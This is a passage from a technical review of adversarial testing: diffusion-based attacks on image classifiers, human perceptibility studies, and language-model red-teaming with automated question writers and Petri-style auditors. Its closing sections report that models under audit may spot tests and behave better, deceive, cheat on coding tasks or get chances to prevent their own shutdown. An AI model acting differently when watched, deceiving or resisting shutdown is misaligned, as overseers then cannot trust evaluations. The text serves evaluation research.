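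Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, also moved from training on learned changes to certifying networks against them. Certification is difficult partly because verification tools approximate a network's functions with straight lines, which fit S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid badly. His thesis includes a method that refines the approximation where it is too loose.

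The most recent work also aims to make the image model more faithful. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replaced the GAN with a small network whose code consists of physical quantities, such as the lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions instead of a box of random numbers. They trained the network on simulated camera images with known conditions. On held-out colour images of the braking scene, it scored 0.823 for structural similarity (1 means identical), compared with 0.489 for a GAN with over 100 times as many parameters.

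They also built a stronger verifier, which combines several methods and divides difficult cells further. The table shows the results for the braking system's 10,000 cells of starting distance and speed.

| Image model | Verifier | Proved safe | Contains an unsafe start | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
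| New model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The complete result is for the older greyscale GAN, which imitates the camera poorly and scored only 0.449 for structural similarity on held-out images. The better colour model still has unresolved cells, nearly all of which the verifier had not yet analysed. The colour result also uses a simpler network to estimate distance than the original colour system, because the original takes much more computation to verify.

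The number of unsafe cells is nearly the same for both image models. This suggests that in many of those cells the car starts too fast and too close to stop, whatever the camera shows. Proving a cell safe depends more on the images, because the car must brake correctly for every image the model can produce.

A more faithful model can still be too narrow. The new network has no random input, so its images vary only with the car's state and the chosen physical quantities. If dirt on the lens is not one of those quantities, the proof does not cover it. The similarity scores are averages over simulated images, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to a real camera.

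## Diffusion models steered towards a classifier's mistakes, and whether people accept the results

Wong and Kolter's generator has to learn each kind of change from pairs of images. Large diffusion models can generate cats and churches in many settings, so since 2023 researchers have searched them for a classifier's errors without collecting pairs. Many of these attacks add the classifier's gradient during image generation. The resulting images look better than the digits and faces produced by early GANs, but the evidence that they still show the intended object is often weaker.

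### Adding a gradient to each denoising step

To draw an image of class $y$, a diffusion model starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works back to a finished image $x_0$. At step $t$, a network estimates the noise $\hat\epsilon_t$ in the current image $x_t$. The sampler removes part of it and adds a little fresh noise:

$$\bar x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\hat\epsilon_t\right) + \sigma_t z_t$$

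Here $\alpha_t$ is a number slightly below 1 that sets how much noise the step removes, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $\alpha_1$ through $\alpha_t$. The fresh noise $z_t$ is standard Gaussian and is scaled by $\sigma_t$.

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, follow each such step with a second one. If $f(y' \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier under attack gives to a chosen wrong class $y'$, the next image is

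$$x_{t-1} = \bar x_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla \log f(y' \mid \bar x_{t-1})$$

The gradient points in the direction that most increases the wrong label's probability, and $s$ sets the size of the shift. The next denoising step starts from the shifted image and removes some of what looks like noise. Huang and Tang use 1,000 steps with $s = 0.3$. When an image is finished, they add noise to it again, shift the result by another gradient step and repeat the process, for three rounds in total. They keep an image only if the classifier labels it $y'$.

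The weak point is that most classifiers have trained on clean images, so their gradients mean little while the picture is still mostly noise. One remedy is to start late. Another is to compute the gradient on the model's current guess at the finished image:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

### What the strength of the push controls

Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, set out the general rule behind guidance, which is to add a multiple of one log-probability gradient to another. If the attack followed this rule exactly at every noise level, its images would come from the distribution

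$$\pi_s(x) \;\propto\; p(x \mid y)\, f(y' \mid x)^s$$

where $p(x \mid y)$ is the diffusion model's own distribution for the true class. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives the two pushes:

$$\nabla \log \pi_s(x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y) + s\,\nabla \log f(y' \mid x)$$

The denoising network supplies the first term and the classifier supplies the second. Actual attacks only approximate this distribution because they apply the classifier to noisy or half-finished images, but the formula explains much of their behaviour.

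Raising $s$ trades realism for success. If $V_s$ is the variance of $\log f(y' \mid x)$ among the images drawn at strength $s$, then

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[\log f(y' \mid x)] = V_s, \qquad \frac{d}{ds}\,\text{KL}(\pi_s \,\|\, p) = s\,V_s$$

Neither quantity can fall as $s$ grows. The wrong answer becomes more probable on average, and the images move further from what the diffusion model would have generated without the attack.

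A made-up example shows where they drift. Suppose someone asks for cats, and the wrong answer is "dog". Of the model's images, 98.9% are clear cats to which the classifier gives a "dog" probability of 0.01. Another 1% are clear cats that it takes for dogs, with a probability of 0.6. The last 0.1% are failures of the generator that really do look like dogs, and they get 0.99. Multiplying each share by $f^s$ and rescaling gives the mix that the attack returns:

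| Strength $s$ | Cats classified correctly | Cats taken for dogs | Images that look like dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 58.6% | 35.5% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 76.9% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 6.3% | 93.7% |

An automatic count includes the last two columns as successes, so its success rate rises from 1.1% to 100%. But the share of genuine errors peaks and then falls sharply, because the classifier is most confident in "dog" when the picture shows a dog.

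The search also cannot reach inputs that the generator never produces, because if $p(x \mid y) = 0$, then $\pi_s(x) = 0$ at every strength $s$. In the line example, no $s$ brings back the missing inputs between 0 and 0.2. A real diffusion model rarely gives an image a probability of exactly zero, because it adds noise as it samples, but an image with a tiny probability can be almost as hard to find. If one cat in a billion is of a kind the classifier gives a "dog" probability of 0.6, raising $s$ makes that kind even rarer relative to the images at 0.99. These attacks therefore miss what diffusion models omit, such as rare classes and small details.

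A large gradient step can still push an image outside the range that the diffusion model would normally generate. The result is then more likely to be a distortion than a real image missing from the model's range.

### New images of a requested class

AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser preceded ScoreAdv. AdvDiff steers a class-conditional diffusion model with the classifier's gradient, much as described above. AdvDiffuser instead runs projected gradient descent on the partly denoised image at each step. All three methods leave the diffusion model's weights fixed. AdvDiff starts from noise rather than a reference photograph, so it relies mainly on conditioning on the requested class to keep the image's label correct.

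ScoreAdv can also take a real photograph of class $y$ as a reference. It computes a map $m$ of the regions that matter most to the classifier's score for $y$, with values between 0 and 1. At every step it blends in a noisy copy of the photograph, $x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}$:

$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow (1-m)\, x_{t-1} + m\, x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}$$

This keeps the important regions close to the photograph. But the map comes from the classifier under attack, and that classifier may rely more on the grass around a cow than on the cow itself.

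Huang and Tang compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, computing each attack on a ResNet-50 and then testing the resulting images on nine other models. FID, in the last column, is the Fréchet distance that Bau and colleagues used for object areas, here computed on the features of a trained network. A lower FID means that a collection of images is more like the real one.

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Average on nine other models | FID |
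|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 94.4% | 23.8% | 72.7 |
| AdvDiffuser | 91.4% | 45.6% | 45.4 |
| AdvDiff | 92.1% | 49.7% | – |
| ScoreAdv | 97.6% | 51.2% | 44.9 |

The advantage of the diffusion attacks is that they transfer better to other models. When ScoreAdv attacked ViT-B, a vision transformer, it succeeded less often on that model (88.7%) but more often on the other models (57.3%).

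The quality comparison somewhat favours ScoreAdv. Another reported score measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between an attacked image and its reference. Converted to brightness levels, the difference is about 7 of 255 for ScoreAdv and about 16 for projected gradient descent. Lin and colleagues allowed 4 on ImageNet. A smaller limit would have made projected gradient descent look better, though its images would probably have transferred less well to other classifiers. The figure of 7 also shows that ScoreAdv's images stayed close to the reference photographs, probably because a small pull towards the photograph adds up over 1,000 steps. This closeness helps keep the original label correct, but it makes the result more of an edit than a new image.

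*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) describes NatADiff, a method published in 2025, as steering sampling towards the region where the true class and the wrong class meet, so that the images fool more models. The main comparisons in that paper and in *ScoreAdv* leave NatADiff out, so its figures can't be compared with those in the table. Images near a class boundary have features of both classes, and people may disagree about what they show, which makes it harder to be sure that the original label still applies.

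### Tuning a model to one photograph

Other attacks start from a given photograph and change it as little as possible. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) borrows its framework from preference optimization, which tunes image generators towards pictures that people like. The attacker's two "preferences" are that the image should resemble the original and that it should fool classifiers. Each is a formula with a gradient, and neither uses human judgements.

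The first stage adds a small set of trainable weights $\Delta\theta$ to Stable Diffusion and adjusts them to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

where $z_t$ is a noisy version of the photograph's compressed code and $c$ is a text prompt. This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, applied to a single photograph, so the model partly memorises that photograph. Without this stage, even slight changes to the starting noise could turn the picture into something else.

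The second stage runs the sampler backwards to find starting noise that reproduces the photograph. It then adjusts this noise over ten rounds to increase the loss of a substitute classifier, changing each value by at most 0.4. It also applies the classifier's gradient directly during the last ten denoising steps. Starting from the original photograph and limiting the changes to 0.4 preserves the content, but the original label is reliable only as long as the picture stays similar enough to the photograph.

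When ResNet-50 was the substitute, 99.7% of the images fooled it, and an average of 88.0% fooled the other nine models. An earlier diffusion attack, ACA, reached 59.5% on those nine. These rates count every misclassified image, including the 6.8% that the models got wrong before any attack. Redrawing the photographs with the tuned model but no attack raised that figure only to 7.6%, so nearly all of the errors come from the search rather than the redrawing.

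Jiang and colleagues measured resemblance with LPIPS, the score that Lin and colleagues used to fit photographs, where 0 means identical. Their images scored 0.23, compared with 0.37 for ACA. When they changed the text prompt's internal code instead of the noise, the score improved to 0.09, but success on the nine models fell to 62.1%. They also tried optimizing both aims at once, with a penalty for moving away from the original. A heavier penalty kept the images closer to the original but made them less effective. The two-stage version reached a better compromise, though it still faces the trade-off that $s$ controls in guided sampling.

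DiffPure, which purifies images with a second diffusion model, gave little protection. After purification, 71.2% of the images still caused errors, compared with 15.4% of clean photographs. As with Defense-GAN, projecting an image onto a generator's output removes little that the generator could have produced itself.

### Ordinary edits requested in words

Both methods need a classifier's gradients. Song, Go and Jung, in September 2026, described an attack that needs only the confidence scores of the model under test. A multimodal language model looks at a photograph and proposes three edits: a new background, different weather or lighting, and a new material or colour for surfaces. An image editor, FLUX.2, carries out each one. The attack then scores the edited image $x_p$ by

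$$J(p) = \max_{c \neq y} F_c(x_p) - F_y(x_p)$$

where $F_c$ is the victim's confidence in class $c$. A positive score means an error. The language model sees which proposals scored best and worst and suggests new ones, while a second routine combines edits and keeps a combination only if it raises the score. The attack may query the victim at most 100 times per photograph.

The attack succeeded on 94.1% of photographs against ResNet-50, with an average of nine queries per success. Against MambaVision, the hardest of the eight models to fool, it succeeded on 77.9%, compared with 20.9% for the best earlier query-based attack. It succeeded most often against two adversarially trained models, at 95.9% and 97.7%. Both had been trained to resist small pixel changes, and changing the weather in a photograph alters its pixels much more.

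The language model is also the only check on the label during the search. It compares the original with the edited image and rejects edits that alter the main object or look implausible. The search continues after each rejection, so the final image, which has fooled the classifier and passed the check, may have taken many attempts. Each attempt is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. The same language model also proposed the edits, so it may overlook the faults it tends to introduce. Colour edits seem the riskiest. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for red foxes and grey foxes, and changing the colour of a fox's coat could turn one into the other.

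In 0.9% to 6.5% of cases, the edit instruction named another ImageNet class. Song, Go and Jung sensibly did not count a prediction of the named class as a success.

They also took the edit instruction found for one photograph of a class and applied it unchanged to 50 new photographs of that class, for 430 classes. Instructions found against a Swin transformer caused errors on 43.4% of these images, averaged over 11 models, which they read as evidence of reusable weaknesses. But simple instructions written without the structured search reached 31.1%, and the models would have misclassified some photographs without any edit. The instructions found against Swin also worked less well on Swin itself (36.7%) than on ResNet-50 (49.5%), so these instructions seem to make pictures harder for models in general more than they exploit a fault particular to Swin.

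### Laser scans with a label for every pixel

A self-driving car's laser scanner, or LiDAR, measures the distance to its surroundings in many directions. These distances can form a picture of 64 by 1,024 pixels, and a segmentation network labels each pixel with a class such as road, car or building. In July 2026, Bouras and colleagues applied guidance to such pictures. Given a map that assigns a class to every pixel, their diffusion model generates a matching scan. The map stays fixed and serves as the correct labels. Halfway through the 50 denoising steps, the attack starts pushing the image towards a higher segmentation loss.

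They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the number of correctly labelled pixels is divided by the number that carry the label in either the map or the network's output. The mIoU is the average of these ratios over the classes. The table gives the relative loss of mIoU on the attacked network and on a second one. FRID is a Fréchet distance from real scans. SegPGD is a pixel-space attack for segmentation networks, and the brackets give its limit on the change to each pixel.

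| Attack | Loss on attacked network | Loss on second network | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106.9 |
| Guidance, $s = 3$ | 25.7% | 18.7% | 98.6 |
| Guidance, $s = 6$ | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Guidance, $s = 10$ | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| SegPGD (0.004) | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD (0.016) | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

From $s = 3$ upwards, attack success and distance from real scans rise together, as the formula predicts. Starting the push earlier has a similar effect. With $s = 6$ and the push starting after a quarter of the steps, the loss on the attacked network rose to 53.6% and FRID rose to 123.2.

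Bouras and colleagues emphasise that guidance at $s = 6$ transfers better than SegPGD at 0.004. But SegPGD at 0.016 beats every setting of their attack on both networks, and has a better FRID than guidance at $s = 6$ or $s = 10$. The remaining argument for guidance is that it produces smoother scans without visible noise, which they support with pictures of one scene.

A bigger problem is that both networks did poorly on generated scans even without an attack. The attacked network had an mIoU of only 9.19 out of 100, and the second network 18.91. A relative loss of 46.8% therefore means a fall from 9.2 to 4.9. Bouras and colleagues attribute the low baseline to the networks' training on real scans, and use relative losses to adjust for it. But the generated scans may also not follow their maps closely. If the generator draws a hedge where the map has a car, a network that labels it "vegetation"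 is right but is marked wrong. The push may make this worse, since it can move or erase the car as well as disguise it. The network's score for cars fell from 42.1 to 5.8 at $s = 6$, and nobody checked how many cars were still there.

### Asking 346 people whether an image looks altered

Papers on these attacks often claim that people can't see the changes. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, built a protocol to test the claim. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as an altered version $x'$ of a real image $x$ that the classifier originally got right. If $h(x)$ is the label that people most often give an image, the altered image must meet three conditions:

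$$h(x') = h(x), \qquad f(x') \neq h(x'), \qquad |\bar r_{\text{altered}} - \bar r_{\text{real}}| \le \Delta$$

Here $\bar r$ is people's average rating of how real the images look, and $\Delta$ is the permitted difference.

People must still see the same object in the altered image, the classifier must mislabel it, and the altered images must on average look about as real as ordinary ones from the same source. The definition excludes images generated from scratch, because they have no original.

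Fazlija and colleagues recruited workers through the website Prolific for sessions of about 18 minutes at a base rate of £9 an hour. The site admitted only people who reported fluent English and normal colour vision. Each participant then had to read five colour-blindness plates without a mistake and pick the altered image in at least five of six pairs. Six more items, hidden in the main task, checked whether participants were paying attention. In the first experiment, 74 of 128 invited workers passed every check. Seventeen failed the colour test despite reporting normal colour vision, some probably through carelessness.

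Those who passed each rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Across six attacks, 346 people gave 34,600 ratings. The photographs came from a hand-picked set of 2,966 ImageNet images, and the attacked network was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255.

Three attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, cAdv recolours it with a colourisation network, and NCF gives each region a colour typical of that kind of region. The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack and ACA alter a photograph's latent code. AdvPP samples from a product of two densities, much like $\pi_s$, in which one factor favours the wrong answer and the other favours closeness to the original.

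| Attack | Success on the network | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Most that people can have rated real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 31% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 11% |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 10% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 20% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 49% |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 28% |

The last column follows from the averages. No rating is below −2, so if the mean is $\mu$, at most a share $(\mu+2)/3$ of the ratings can be +1 or +2. People therefore accepted at most about half of AdvPP's images and a tenth of NCF's.

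Fazlija and colleagues required evidence that the two averages differ by less than 0.2 before calling an attack imperceptible. Finding no significant difference would not be enough, since a small study can miss a large difference. None of the six attacks met the 0.2 requirement, and the smallest gap, for AdvPP, was 1.1.

The test was hard to pass because participants had just practised spotting edits and were looking for them, whereas someone scrolling past a picture might notice nothing. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that the network's adversarial training may also have forced the attacks to change images more heavily than their inventors had needed to. The ratings cover only images that had fooled this network. Still, the gaps are so large that neither point is likely to justify a general claim that the changes are invisible.

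The study didn't ask participants what the pictures showed, so it measures the third condition of its definition but not the first. It also doesn't report what share of images people judged both unmodified and correctly labelled. For AdvPP that share can't exceed the 49% in the table, and for the other attacks it must be below 49%.

### Automatic scores that disagree with people

The attack papers evaluate their images mainly with automatic scores, some of which are high for images that people reject. Jiang and colleagues report an aesthetic score of 5.38 for ACA's images, compared with 4.99 for the original photographs. But according to Fazlija and colleagues, ACA's images only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object in an abstract way. In tests by Song, Go and Jung, NCF's images had a similarity of 0.95 or more to the originals in the features of a large vision network,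 compared with about 0.8 for their own attack. Yet people found NCF's strange colours the easiest of all to spot.

Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automatic scores into one ranking. NCF came first, ACA came last, and AdvPP, which people liked best, came second to last. They conclude that automatic scores can't replace human judgement.

That conclusion is probably right, but part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. They computed the scores on each attack's successful images, of which NCF had about 2,700 and AdvPP about 240. A Fréchet distance estimated from few images comes out too high, and a small selection of photographs also differs from the full set in content. The two attacks with the fewest images, AdvPP and SemAdv, had the largest distances (1,865 and 1,329), and NCF, with the most, had the smallest (147). The number of images may explain much of that order. Scores for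 single images don't have this problem, and the best of the 15 they tested rarely correlated above 0.3 with human ratings. For cAdv, AdvPP and ACA, the correlation was near zero.

They also asked GPT-4o to rate the images, which cost at most about $5 per attack, compared with £215 for a human study. It accepted 96% of the real photographs and gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks, but to only 61% for ACA and 29% for AdvPP. A model like this is useful for rejecting crude edits early, but it was least reliable on the two attacks where people were also least certain. This matters for the attack that searches for edits in words, which uses a language model for the final check. That model checks whether the object is intact, which is a different question from the one GPT-4o was asked, and nobody has compared its judgements with people's.

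### When the picture no longer shows the intended object

An altered look makes an attack less convincing, but a changed label means that the test has found no error at all. Huang and Tang define their adversarial examples as

$$\{\,x \in G(z, y, x^{\text{ref}}) : f(x) = y'\,\}$$

where $G$ is the diffusion model. Nothing in this definition requires people to see $y$. The class requested from the model simply counts as the true one. In their 2018 work with GANs, Song and colleagues had at least relied on human labels.

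If a share $u$ of the images that fool a classifier no longer show class $y$, the rate of genuine errors is the success rate times $1-u$. Small differences in $u$ can therefore reverse a ranking. ScoreAdv leads AdvDiff by 51.2% to 49.7% on the nine other models, but that lead would disappear if $u$ were three percentage points higher for ScoreAdv than for AdvDiff.

Transfer to other models makes the problem worse, because a picture that really shows a dog will also get the answer "dog" from every good model. The attack papers treat transfer as a strength, and it can be one, since different networks often share the same faults. In the GAN studies of Song and Dunn, other classifiers read most of the images correctly, which was some of the best evidence that the digits were still valid. An attack whose images fool 88% of other models lacks that evidence. NatADiff is designed to transfer by moving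 images towards the place where two classes meet, which is also where the true label is most likely to change.

An attack that stays close to an original photograph is less likely to change the image's true label. The prompt-based version of the attack by Jiang and colleagues has an LPIPS score of 0.09, so it probably leaves most objects recognisable, and it still fools other models 62% of the time. Label change is therefore unlikely to explain all of the reported success of diffusion attacks. It matters more for images generated from scratch at high strength, and for ImageNet's many similar classes. The dataset has over a hundred dog breeds, and a slightly shorter muzzle can be enough to change which breed a picture shows. Few paid workers would notice, so a majority vote among them would not settle the label.

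### Must the image also look unmodified?

Researchers agree that the label must stay correct, but they disagree about the third condition in the SCOOTER definition, that people can't tell the altered images from the source photographs. In 2018, Song and colleagues required only a recognisable class and realism, and Dunn and colleagues required only a recognisable class. Fazlija and colleagues include the third condition and attribute it to earlier work, including the bird-or-bicycle contest. The contest's rules don't seem to support that reading, since they allowed image editing.

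Which side is right depends on what the test is for. Someone who uploads banned pictures past an automatic filter may not care whether they look edited, so long as viewers recognise the content, but an attacker who also has to get past a human moderator does. For a developer who wants to know how a system will behave in ordinary use, an edited look suggests that the input might never occur, but doesn't prove it, because real photographs can look wrong too. Participants gave real photographs an average of about 0.9 out of 2, and less when the altered images were harder to spot. Photographs of a street under orange sodium lamps or in wildfire smoke might well fail such a test, although a car's camera has to handle those conditions.

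Fazlija and colleagues partly allow for this by comparing altered images with their source rather than an ideal of realism, so a blurry edit of a blurry photograph can pass. However, an edit that shows a real but unusual scene will still count against the attack if the source contains few such scenes, and worst-case tests are often most useful on those inputs.

The condition also applies to averages, so meeting it doesn't show that any particular image looks unmodified. Suppose real photographs have a mean rating of 0.9, and 95% of an attack's images have the same mean, but everyone rates the other 5% as definitely modified. The attack's mean is then about 0.76, which is within the permitted 0.2 of the mean for real photographs. A tester who reports the worst image found could be reporting one from that 5%.

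## Language models that write test inputs for other language models

A language model can also serve as the generator. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to write questions and another to answer them. A classifier scored each answer, and a question counted as a success if its answer was offensive. The questions have no true label that the search could accidentally change, as can happen in a search over digits. The method's weak point is the classifier, which may misjudge an answer.

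### From plain sampling to reinforcement learning

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and also used Gopher to write the questions. In the simplest method, Gopher continued a prompt that began a list of questions. This produced half a million different questions, and the chatbot gave offensive answers to 3.7% of them.

They then put five of these questions into the prompt as examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the answer was offensive and $T$ is 0.1. A question with an $r$ of 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with an $r$ of 0.1. They also trained the question-writing model directly on the successful questions. Finally, they continued its training with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and error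 to increase a reward. The reward was higher when the classifier gave the answer a higher probability of being offensive.

They measured variety with Self-BLEU, a score that is high when a question shares many short runs of words with others from the same method. No method had both the highest failure rate and the most variety. Putting examples in the prompt raised the failure rate and kept variety about the same. Training on the successful questions raised it about as much but reduced variety. Reinforcement learning pushed the failure rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, its questions were about as varied and effective as those written by people paid to provoke a chatbot.

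The models also found faults that people had missed. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases that most often marked an offensive reply, and 37 of them never appeared in the human-written dataset. Of the questions people wrote, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the plainly sampled ones.

### Why rewarding only success reduces variety

If the question writer produces question $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$, and $R(x)$ is the reward for that question, reinforcement learning tries to maximise

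$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,R(x)$$

This is an average of the rewards, so it is highest when the model asks only the best question. If a thousand questions are equally good, asking one of them every time scores as well as asking all of them. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues point out in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) that training reinforces the first few questions that succeed and gives no extra reward for finding others.

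The usual remedy is a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the best distribution under a penalty of weight $\tau$:

$$\pi^*(x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\tau}$$

A diffusion model steered towards a classifier's mistakes follows a distribution of the same form. Every question that $\pi_0$ could generate keeps some probability, which the paper presents as proof against mode collapse, but that probability can be tiny. Suppose two kinds of question are equally common under $\pi_0$ and have rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. With $\tau = 0.4$, the higher-reward kind becomes 2.7 times as common as the lower-reward kind. With $\tau = 0.04$, it becomes 22,000 times as common, and a test of 5,000 questions would include none of the lower-reward kind about 80% of the time.

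*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the objective of maximising average reward. The KL penalty counteracts the pressure to collapse but doesn't remove its source. The paper instead divides each outcome's reward by its probability, so that the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

### Rewarding new questions

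Hong and colleagues added two terms to the reward and the KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. The $B_i$ are curiosity rewards. One falls when a question shares many runs of words with earlier questions, and the other falls when its meaning is similar to theirs. A question therefore earns less each time the model repeats it. The entropy bonus doesn't depend on earlier questions, so a model can earn it by choosing at random among questions it has already asked.

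They measured variety only among questions whose answers exceeded a given toxicity score, since random text would be varied but useless. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model, curiosity rewards gave much more variety at about the same success rate. On two models trained to follow instructions, they also raised the success rate. Of the simpler methods, a heavier KL penalty increased variety but lowered the success rate, and more random sampling gave much less variety than the curiosity rewards did.

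The search also found 196 prompts to which Llama 2, a model trained to avoid toxic answers, gave answers that the classifier labelled toxic. The printed examples are milder than that label suggests. In one, the answer was that children cannot do anything for their parents, which is silly but hardly toxic, and the classifier gave it a score of 85%. As with the digit 1 in Song and colleagues' experiments, a larger share of the results are false alarms when the model has fewer real faults.

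A varied set of questions can still miss whole kinds of failure, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. *PROBE* (2026), which tests an agent that handles travel requests, measures coverage by counting how many of 20 written policies the agent breaks at least once. An audit that finds violations of 12 policies has 60% coverage, however many times it finds each one. Testers want this kind of measure, but it covers only faults that somebody has already written a policy about.

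### A gap of search budget

An image generator may be unable to produce some kinds of input at all. A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment some probability, so almost any text has a probability above zero. What matters is how many samples the tester can afford. If the model writes a certain question once in ten million tries, the chance of seeing it in 100,000 samples is

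$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{100{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

It would take about seven million samples to have an even chance of drawing the question at least once. If users asked it at the same rate, it would come up about 100 times in a billion queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed models handle billions of queries a day, while test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands.

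Sampling settings can reduce an unlikely question's probability to zero. At each step, Perez and colleagues sampled only from the most likely words that together made up 95% of the probability. This keeps out gibberish, but it also rules out any question that needs a word outside that set at any point.

Changing the prompt can help far more than drawing more samples. When Perez and colleagues asked a language model for questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of the chatbot's 100,000 replies contained a phone number, but someone first had to think of testing for them.

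Jones and colleagues try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each question, they estimate the probability $p$ of a bad answer, even if none has occurred yet, and convert it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. The score that only one question in $n$ exceeds rises roughly linearly with $\log n$, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a larger $n$. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the test questions and the later ones come from the same distribution, so it can't correct for a test that lacks a kind of question users ask.

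### Auditors that invent a whole situation

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) applies the same idea to longer interactions. A language model called the auditor receives a short written scenario, or seed. It plays the user and makes up the results when the model under test opens a file or sends an email. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else. Another language model, the judge, then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. Anthropic says Petri has since moved to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

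People write the seeds, and Anthropic found that models were not very good at inventing scenarios from scratch, although they could turn one seed into many variants. The kinds of situation a test covers therefore depend mostly on the list of seeds, which grew from 111 to 181 in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026). A longer list should find more, but its length doesn't show what share of real situations it covers. Anthropic also warns that the absolute scores depend on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could bring out a given behaviour.

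*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the results also depend on the choice of scenarios and judge. The researchers combined six kinds of deception with four conversational situations and wrote five scenarios for each combination. Situations outside this grid cannot affect the result. The table shows the percentage of transcripts that each judge considered free of deception.

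| Judge | GPT-5.5 under test | Opus 4.7 under test | Grok 4.3 under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

All three judges scored the same transcripts, but GPT-5.5 ranked first, second or last depending on the judge. Changing the model that played the user raised GPT-5.5's score from 82% to above 90%. Repeating the conversations with nothing changed gave scores between 82% and 87%.

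### Models that notice the test

An unrealistic audit can hide a language model's errors, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In image tests, an unrealistic input usually adds errors that may never matter in practice. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which some models said they suspected a test in 17% to 21% of audits. A model may also suspect a test without saying so, so these figures are a lower bound on how often the models suspected one.

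Petri 2.0 added more detailed seeds and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible steps. Together, these changes reduced spoken suspicion by a median of 47% on Anthropic's Claude models. They also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models overlooked them, so a lower rate of misbehaviour did not always mean better conduct.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism without relying on what the model says. A judge sees an audit next to a transcript from real use and picks the one it thinks is real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly picks the audit, so a judge that could not tell them apart would give about 50%. Standard Petri audits of coding tasks scored 4.6%. Giving the auditor real codebases, tool descriptions and system prompts (the standing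 instructions a model receives before a conversation) raised this to 32.8%. How often the model cheated on the tasks did not change significantly, so the added realism did not expose hidden misconduct here.

Using real resources helped less when the scenario itself was strange. When the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with real resources, and rewriting the seed as well raised it only to 19.3%. But the judge also gave low scores to real conversations that contained harmful requests, so a low score may mean only that a conversation is unusual, as with the photographs that Fazlija and colleagues had people rate.

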